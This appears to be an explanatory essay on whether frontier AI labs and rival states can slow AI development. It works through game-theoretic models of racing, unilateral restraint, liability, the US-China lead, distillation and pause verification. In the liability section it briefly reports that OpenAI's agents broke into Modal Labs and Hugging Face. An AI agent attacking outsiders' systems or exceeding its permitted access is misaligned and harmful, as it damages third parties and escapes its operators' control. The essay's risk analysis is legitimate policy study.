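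The direction of the result is more robust than its size. When Gan starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%. The prize then explains, on average, 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed pace. The result also depends on safety knowledge growing with time. Without that growth, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

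The unlimited common rule is also much stricter than anything Amodei has proposed, cutting the share of compute for capability research more than 800-fold. The takeoff period still grows less than fourfold, because the labs' total compute keeps doubling every six months and because in this model a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. A delay of at most a year is closer to Amodei's hope of gaining a year or two, and with that limit the risk falls only to 47%.

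### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then lets one lab slow down alone and works out how the other two would respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the model, one lab's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. This supports the companies' preference for a common rule, but not their claim that acting alone is nearly useless, since a fall in risk from 75% to 57% would be very large. Most of that fall doesn't depend on how the rivals respond. By the model's formula, the risk would still drop to about 61% if the other two labs carried on as before, because one fewer lab would be developing AI at full speed.

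Under the same formulas, the lab that cuts its research to 0.06% finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. A lab that cuts to 10% keeps a chance of about 19%, and one that finishes a month late keeps almost 32%. Lost business is therefore a strong argument against a drastic unilateral slowdown but a weak one against a short slowdown.

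However, Gan's model does not include a careless successor. All three labs in the model spend the same share on safety, and the lab that holds back keeps its compute. In reality, that lab's engineers, customers and investors might move to a rival and make it faster. Unilateral restraint would then achieve less than it does in the model, and it might achieve nothing if the rival were also less careful.

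### Can rivals hold back without a rule?

Gan argues that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But the labs in Gan's model choose their pace once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can see each other's capabilities and change speed at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster, which grows with the gap. Each firm cares only about its own profits, which rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

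In this model, the outcome depends on how dangerous it is for a firm to get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, mutual racing is stable, but lasting mutual restraint between firms that start level is not. If the danger is high, the reverse is true. In between, the firms may settle into either, as in a trust game. When restraint is stable and one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up. The leader goes as far beyond the safety level as serves its interests, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up, so a purely selfish leader sometimes pauses while its rival is still racing.

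This is awkward for executives who describe the danger as extreme and also say that competition leaves them no choice. The greater they believe the danger is, the more reason they have to hold back to protect their own profits. Their best defence is that rivals can't see each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rivals respond. Frontier developers do keep unreleased models, so the problem is real, but they could reduce it by disclosing more.

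Biologists once paused some of their research without a law requiring it. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). They feared, for example, that bacteria might acquire new resistance to antibiotics or carry genes from tumour viruses. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

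Those biologists were competing too, for discoveries and reputation. But a biologist who broke the pause in secret would have gained little, because scientists earn credit by publishing and a paper would have exposed the breach. An AI company can profit from secret research by using the new model internally, or by selling it later without saying when it was built. Governments also had leverage over the biologists through research funding. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 that bound the researchers it funded, but not private firms. The commercial race came after the pause. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

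Homeland Security Newswire compares the AI industry to a gold rush, with Anthropic and OpenAI both seeking dominance before selling shares to the public. The Asilomar scientists also gave up much less. Their pause covered a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, whereas pacing would hold back the AI companies' main product, perhaps for years. Asilomar is therefore decent evidence that competitors can agree to a short, narrow pause when it is hard to profit from cheating, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether companies would accept a long one.

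### The race to the top

Amodei has a further reason for staying at the front, which he calls the race to the top. A leading company can develop safety techniques and publish them for others to adopt. Its responsible practices also attract good staff, and rivals copy those practices to avoid losing recruits. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. On this view, a company that dropped back would lose influence over how others build AI.

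The response to his September essay shows some sign of this. Altman quickly matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. According to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that his company was quickly raising the share of its effort that goes into alignment, and that alignment could become the factor that limits scaling. But these were promises, and neither required anyone to slow down. Rivals are most likely to copy practices that help with recruitment and do little to slow them down.

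Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi argues that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic encourages others to join that race as well as follow its example, which isn't worth it if even Anthropic's own safety standards are inadequate. Amodei also accepts that a company in second place can still raise others' standards, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for being first, although it doesn't establish how much influence a company would lose by dropping back.

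Better safety can make racing more attractive. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But because development is safer, they spend more on capabilities, and the risk falls only to 66%. The extra spending cancels about a quarter of the benefit. A successful race to the top would still make AI safer in this model, but it would not slow the labs down, and a company could not cite it as a substitute for pacing.

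### "Go ahead"

David Sacks rejected the companies' whole argument on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March. In a post reproduced at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote. He argued that their two companies have a duopoly by any reasonable measure and say their lead is growing, so they need nobody's permission. He added that they have selfish reasons to slow down, because customers already punish unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack would expose them to huge product-liability claims. If they refuse to act without their preferred regulations, he said, he will conclude that they wanted regulatory capture or were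 running "an election-season psyop".

Sacks is right that no law requires a company to train its next model as fast as possible. His description of the market is also plausible. Alberto, who is far more sympathetic to Amodei, also thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. This weakens the claim that a less careful company would soon take the leader's place, at least among American firms. But two companies still have an incentive to race. In Gan's model, two labs take 27.7 months and run a 53% risk, which is better than the result for three labs, but the risk is still far above the 6% under a common rule.

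Sacks also said that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence would be for the two companies to "agree not to build it". The companies say they need such a joint commitment, but in the same post he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel. He may think they could agree without an exemption, but he did not explain how, and an agreement between the two dominant firms to hold back a product is the kind that regulators are meant to scrutinize under competition law.

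### Does liability already price the danger?

Customers and courts restrain companies in different ways, and Sacks does not distinguish between them. A customer who pays for a coding agent will object if it deletes the wrong files, but has much less reason to object if it does the job well and damages a stranger's computers along the way. OpenAI's agents broke into Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face, according to Axios, and neither company was harmed as a customer of the model that attacked it. Other customers may have become more cautious afterwards, as Sacks suggests, but they would be protecting themselves, and no customer's choice of supplier makes an AI company pay for the harm it does to outsiders.

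Liability is meant to fill that gap by letting the injured party claim compensation. It is becoming stricter in Europe, where the law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under strict liability, a producer can owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody proves negligence. Theory supports Sacks on the direction of liability's effect. According to Fudenberg and Koh, firms would find it easier to hold back if they also bore some of society's losses. Gan also tests a case in which each lab takes full account of the danger its research poses to its rivals' businesses. The prize would still tempt the labs, but the risk would fall from 75% to 33%.

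The threat of compensation works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm to others is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion, and it has reason to take only a tenth of the danger into account. In a catastrophe of the kind Gan models, there might be no court left to hear the claim. The threat is also weak for small incidents. Compensation for something as small as the Hugging Face break-in would not slow anyone down, even if Amodei is right that a more capable group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

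Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In passages from his November essay that thezvi quotes and endorses, he writes that AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that a company should not escape a claim merely by complying with them. This answers, at least for Amodei, Sacks's charge that the companies want an approval process to replace product liability. But Amodei would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, a weaker standard than strict liability. Under that standard, a stranger hacked by a model would bear the loss if the developer had taken reasonable care.

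## What happens if the leader slows and a follower keeps developing?

A rule covering all American companies could stop them from racing each other, but it would not bind developers in China. Suppose the United States adopts such a rule, China doesn't, and Chinese developers overtake the American ones. The most capable models then belong to developers that may take fewer precautions, and the world has gained only a few months of extra safety research. The United States has also given up an advantage it could have used to negotiate a joint limit. If AI is doing most of the research by then, the United States may never catch up.

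In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, quotes Amodei's September essay on why a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if nothing went wrong, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down, but he has also argued the opposite. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, he said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts.

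How worrying this is depends partly on the size of the lead and partly on how fast a follower would advance without a leader to learn from.

### How far behind are the followers?

Late-2026 estimates of the gap range from about three months to about nine, mainly because they compare different models on different tests. The shortest is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general scale for comparing models over time, and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November,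 and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity than in general capability. In October, Barry compared models on an index of hacking skills compiled by the research group Epoch AI (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. On its general index, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months for the first part of the year. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

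A few months' lag can also leave a follower with most of the leader's ability. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the evaluation company Vals tested how well models could break into simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek completed 73%. The difference was larger in the harder of two scenarios, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

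For Chinese models in general, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch's long-run average gap of about seven months. It adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months without that adjustment. Neither figure covers China's closed models separately. That probably matters little for now, since most Chinese developers release the weights of their best models, but it would matter if they stopped. Raschka also warns that private models may have reached the same scores earlier, so three months is best read as the gap between released models, not between the best models laboratories have internally.

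### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

All these figures measure the length of the lead. Someone deciding whether to slow down also needs to know the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would take to reach the leader if the leader stopped today. The lead and the catch-up time would be equal if the follower kept developing at the same speed. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the follower would slow down, because much of its progress comes from the leader.

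In Gan's model a follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, *a*. Diffusion, which covers whatever it learns from the leader's ideas, publications, products or stolen secrets, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is therefore a + δG. Once the leader halts, every month of progress narrows the gap and leaves less to learn from the leader. The follower slows down as it approaches, and draws level after

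T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here G₀ is the gap when the leader halts, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader beforehand, the lead was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

T* / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

This ratio is 1 when the follower learns nothing from the leader, and it rises as diffusion becomes more important.

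If the lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12, the ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion therefore supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress when the leader halts. The table shows this example through the year, counting one month of the follower's earlier progress as one unit of capability.

| Months since the leader halted | Gap remaining | Follower's progress per month |
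|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

In this example, a leader that stops also slows the follower. The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By the time it catches up, it is advancing at a fifth of its former speed, because its own research is its only remaining source of progress.

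However, the 12 months are an assumption. Gan again takes illustrative figures from the AI Futures Project, for both the lead and the catch-up time, and works backwards to the 80%. Nobody has measured that share directly, and it depends heavily on the inputs. With the same catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight. Gan's fuller model, in which AI speeds up research and compute doubles every six months, gives 81% for the six-month case. But if the follower in that model keeps pace entirely through its own research, it catches up in six months, the same length as the lead.

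ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs, lets the Chinese labs make up about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a follower can also wait for training data to become cheaper, hear about new techniques, or steal them.

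IFP's figures support Gan's general point but suggest a shorter catch-up time. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute should progress at about a quarter of the leader's speed on its own. Gan's main example assumes only 13%, which corresponds to less than 2% of the leader's research compute. In a variant that assumes 27%, diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress, and it catches up in 9.1 months instead of 12. If IFP is right about compute, and Chinese labs use theirs as well as American labs do, that variant is more realistic.

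How long the leader can halt still depends on the size of its lead. In the simpler version of the model, a follower that owes 80% of its progress to diffusion needs twice the length of the lead to catch up, whatever the lead is. A three-month lead, as in Raschka's comparison, would then allow a halt of six months, while ChinaTalk's nine months would allow 18. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Eighteen months would be enough for one year but not two, and six months would be too short for either.

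### How far can the leader slow without losing its place?

Amodei does not want the leader to stop, and a leader that only slows down keeps its lead for longer than one that stops. Suppose the leader advances at a steady speed v, and the follower's own research advances at speed a. The gap G then changes by v − a − δG each month and approaches (v − a)/δ. If v is at least as large as a, the gap never reaches zero. The follower overtakes only if v is smaller than a and both continue at those speeds for long enough.

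In the six-month example, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's original speed. The leader could therefore cut its speed by almost 80% and still stay ahead, but it would lose some of its safety margin. At half speed, the gap would settle at about 2.2 units. If the leader then had to stop, the follower would catch up in less than seven months instead of 12.

In Gan's fuller model, the threshold is about 0.86% of the leader's compute, compared with the 50% that a racing developer spends on capability research. A leader that cut the share to 0.5% would lose its lead after about 20 months. In Gan's model of three competing labs, the very strict common rule cuts the share to 0.06%, which would let a foreign follower overtake in under 14 months. That rule reduced the risk of catastrophe to 6% only because the model included no foreign developers.

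If the follower's own research runs at a quarter of the leader's speed, as IFP's compute figures suggest, the same formula gives a higher threshold of about 3% of compute. That is still far below the level implied by anything Amodei has proposed. On these assumptions, the leader could pace development and keep its lead, but it would lose that lead in a unilateral pause of several years. Keeping the lead doesn't guarantee safety, since Gan also finds that some domestic limits increase the danger worldwide.

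ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion about two kinds of American rules. Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute falls back less than one might expect. The other kind of rule would require companies to test new models for longer before release. If imitating American models speeds up Chinese labs by six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new material to learn from. Like Musk's idea of withholding new capabilities from the public, though, this would not be pacing.

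All these calculations fix the follower's behaviour in advance, which is their weak point. If the Chinese government saw a chance to take the lead, it might spend much more on its own developers, whose revenues are small. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. China also has advantages that benchmarks don't capture. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, examines several of them and doubts that they would make much difference during a slowdown. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers lack the advanced chips needed to turn more of it into useful compute. The flow of researchers also still favours American labs. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

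### Slowing the follower as well

Amodei proposes lengthening the democracies' lead so that they can slow down by more. Anthropic makes the same case in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, arguing that the democracies' main task is to avoid squandering their advantage in compute. In Gan's terms, export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment reduce the follower's own research, while action against distillation and better protection of secrets reduce diffusion.

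Moderately slowing either the follower's own research or diffusion would delay catch-up by only a few months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would add 1.5 months to the 12-month catch-up time, halving the growth of its research capacity would add 1.3, and halving the rate of diffusion would add 2.9. Gan does not consider what these measures would cost or whether they would work.

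They have more effect if the leader continues at full speed for a while after introducing them. In the simple version of the example, a follower whose diffusion rate had halved could no longer keep pace. The gap would grow from six units towards 12, taking about ten months to get halfway, and the catch-up time would rise from 12 months towards 24. That fits Amodei's hope of widening the lead over three to five years, but the leader would have to keep developing at full speed while the lead widened, and METR's assessment suggests that AI is already making development faster.

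Whether the measures would work is also disputed. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* collected reactions from researchers who doubted that compute was such a strong barrier. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, said a small, talented team had made up for much of the compute shortage. He also noted that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China, which makes part of the export controls pointless. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind thought the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Yet by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was still 95 days behind at its release. Its success shows that a follower can stay close with scarce compute, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant. ChinaTalk thinks that American labs, which can run many more experiments,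 probably also make more of the discoveries about efficiency.

The controls may also tighten. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies could soon lose access to the chips they rent abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could increase China's lag to as much as nine months.

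Distillation now happens on a large scale. In February, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese developers, according to ChinaTalk's summary of its disclosures. About 13 million came from a MiniMax campaign focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. In September, Anthropic reported 151 million exchanges in a campaign by Alibaba. Defences have also improved. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

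Those figures probably overstate the protection. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning protects agentic coding least, because the customer still sees which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and can check whether the code works. A Chinese lab can train on those actions without the hidden reasoning. This gap matters because a model that codes well can help to build its successor.

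### Can the leader hold a rival back and also ask for its cooperation?

Amodei wants the United States to restrict China's access to chips and to negotiate limits on AI with it. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept limits that preserve its disadvantage while the United States is trying to increase that disadvantage. Bauschard raises the more dangerous possibility that an overwhelming American lead might look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

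Amodei had answered part of this charge in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, saying that export controls and concern about a race "aren't really opposed". He argued that if the United States and China were nearly level, the technology's economic and military value would make it rational for both to keep pushing, and almost nothing would stop them. With a clear lead, he said, the United States could slow down without immediately falling behind. Gan's model partly supports him, because the closer a rival is in compute, the less time there is to respond if it breaks an agreement.

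A lead helps the leader to hold back, but that doesn't explain why the follower would. China might accept a deal because it feared the technology, or because it expected to lose the race otherwise. It might equally decide to build its own chips as fast as possible. The two policies would fit together better if the United States offered to relax the controls in return for verifiable restraint, since China would then gain something by agreeing, whereas it gains nothing from a promise to keep the lead as large as possible.

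It also gives the United States no point at which to start slowing. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. Amodei likewise wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Without a target, any sign of Chinese progress can justify waiting longer. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

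### Would losing the lead be decisive?

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would bring military domination. He wants to know which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. A model can fall from first to second on a benchmark within a month without any change in what either country can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it could use AI to attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways the United States could not detect, counter or recover from. But that advantage would come from a particular capability that worked reliably and at scale, which a general leaderboard does not measure.

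National power also depends on much besides models. A country that wants a fleet of AI-driven drones needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained units. Bauschard points out that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China by available estimates, so it would keep some advantages even if it lost first place in models. But the same reasoning can also support Amodei. Bauschard accepts that China might be better at putting AI into factories and robots. According to Qian, some people therefore regard frontier models as the one advantage America must keep. If China is better at using AI in this way, a small Chinese lead in models could matter more than an American lead of the same size.

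The length of the follower's lead would also matter. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader halts for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower catches up after a year and moves ahead, but it then has no one to learn from, and its own research is slow. The leader's compute has kept growing, so after restarting it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at about month 40. If winning means building such AI first, the follower's two years ahead would be decisive only if it could use them to do something irreversible, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

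Nuclear weapons and the threat of retaliation might prevent that today, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), whose work Gan cites, note that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. Recursive self-improvement could also turn a short lead into a long one, if each new model helped its owner to pull further ahead. So far, American companies have led by several months without giving the United States the power to dominate China. This is evidence against the idea that any lead is decisive, but it is weaker evidence about much more capable systems. Bauschard doubts that anyone could rely on those systems. He asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, armies and alliances.

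Amodei also worries that Chinese developers would run alignment risks. That danger depends on when the follower reaches a dangerous level of capability and how much anyone has learned about safety by then, not on who leads. A badly aligned model could cause a catastrophe even if it were six months behind the best one. In the worked example, the follower reaches the leader's present level after six months if the leader keeps going, and after 12 if it halts.

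## When would rival states gain by agreeing, and how long would an agreement hold?

A leader could slow down more safely if the follower slowed down too. Many people doubt that rival states would agree to this, because each might gain by carrying on while the other held back. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in 2025 that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that the head of Alibaba had just announced more than $53 billion of investment in pursuit of superintelligence.

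Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the calls for a stop in 2023 and 2025, so the conclusion is unsurprising. But the paper includes its formulas, so readers can see how far the conclusion depends on the assumptions.

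### When would a state rather stop than race?

In the model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make the work as safe as possible. Racing makes a state more likely to get there first, but a state that races and gets there first has a 15% chance of losing control. Each state faces three possible outcomes: it wins safely, its rival wins safely, or a catastrophe ruins both.

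Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. There, competing teams skimp on safety to get ahead, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can make the danger worse. Armstrong and his co-authors treated caution as a matter of degree. Roussel and colleagues give states only two options, because they think governments really decide in that way, and they allow a catastrophe to cost more than victory is worth. Four variables then determine what each state does:

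- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead, and so how likely it is to win if both behave alike.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with a safe win worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure the states are that anyone can build superintelligence, and what it would take. When it is high, a burst of speed does less to improve a state's chances.

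Depending on these variables, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds".

| World | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Catastrophe would cost so much that racing isn't worth it |
| **Preemption** | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than a catastrophe |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race | Each will pause only if it expects the other to |
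| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader would probably win anyway, while the follower sees a chance to overtake |

The Trust world is a trust game, and the prisoner's dilemma falls within Preemption.

Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's two settings. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, valued at 1, and otherwise gets nothing, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 81.8%. It keeps control in 85% of those wins and suffers a catastrophe, valued at −C, in the other 15%. Racing is therefore worth 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C, which is less than the value of pausing if C is above about 1.6.

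If the rival is racing, the same state needs a much stronger reason to pause. Pausing lowers its own chance of winning from 50% to 18.2%, but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, since the rival will probably win and may lose control. Pausing is better only if C is above 8.9. Two level rivals are therefore in Preemption when C is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9.

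On a scale where losing to the rival is 0 and winning is 1, a figure of 1.6 means that a government thinks losing control is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the gap between defeat and victory. A government that expected loss of control to kill everyone might easily rate it that badly. It would have to fear losing control much more than that to stop while its rival raced.

### How much depends on the 15%?

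The 15% is a judgment. Roussel and colleagues note that the median expert forecast for human extinction is about 5%. Among more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of very grave outcomes, and in an earlier survey the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. The 15% lies between these numbers but doesn't follow from them. The model requires an estimate of the extra danger of racing compared with careful development, which forecasts of how AI will turn out overall don't provide.

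By the paper's formulas, two level rivals prefer to pause when the cost of catastrophe is above these values:

| Assumptions | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk, and racing gains a third as much speed | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 5% risk, and racing gains as much speed as before | 6.8 | 32 |

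The last two rows differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that speed is proportional to risk. A state that accepts a third of the risk also gains a third of the speed, so racing becomes safer but less useful. On that assumption, cutting the risk to 5% makes a joint pause harder to reach and a lone pause easier. If racing were just as fast but only a third as dangerous, states would have to fear catastrophe far more before either kind of pause made sense. Someone who thinks the risk is almost zero would consider hardly any catastrophe bad enough to justify stopping.

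The size of the lead matters too. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. Once C is above 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because racing would add danger without much improving its chances. The follower has no real hope of winning without speed, so it keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. Between those values, the states are in Subversion. Above 3.6, a joint pause is the only stable outcome, and neither state has to rely on trust as evenly matched rivals do. On this account, Amodei's plan to widen the American lead would make the United States more willing to hold back and China less willing, unless China was already very frightened of losing control.

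This model makes pausing unrealistically attractive because it assumes that a pause removes all the danger, has no drawbacks, and still ends with one of the two states building superintelligence safely. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits and might leave some of the risk. The states in the model also choose only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, a pause might stop being rational when further safety work achieved little and the fear of being overtaken grew. They acknowledge that even if both states wanted an agreement, it could fail for lack of verification.

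### What would keep a state to its promise?

A state that has agreed to pause can secretly continue its research. Gan models this problem in a second model, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where the leader and the follower agree to stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research. The table below shows the payoffs in the main example before either country pays for monitoring, with the leader's first in each cell.

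| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without checks, the choice between pausing and advancing is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan calculates the payoffs from assumptions about what each government wants. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one advances while the other pauses and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A joint pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while advancing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan has no evidence for the values of survival and control, so the payoffs are illustrative. But in this model, even governments that care this much about control do better if both pause than if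 both race.

The chance of being caught while the other side can still respond deters a country from advancing in secret. If inspectors find the breach in time, the honest country restarts its own programme, and the cheat ends up in a contested race worth 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Let p be the chance of detection in time. Cheating is then worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is no better than the 2.5 from honesty once p reaches about 32%. Inspections could therefore remove the gain from cheating even if they missed about two breaches in three.

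The threat to restart also has to be believable. In this example it is, because the honest country gets 1.0 from responding to a breakout and only 0.6 from waiting.

Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. A follower that cheated from the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Monitoring with a 32% chance of detecting the cheating within those 12 months costs each country 0.86, which leaves each with a net gain of 0.64.

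### Why a pause gets harder to keep

The two countries stop improving their models, but in Gan's example their compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later can therefore use more chips and close the same gap in less time. That leaves less time to detect cheating, so both countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret advance needs to catch up | Monitoring cost per country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
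|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

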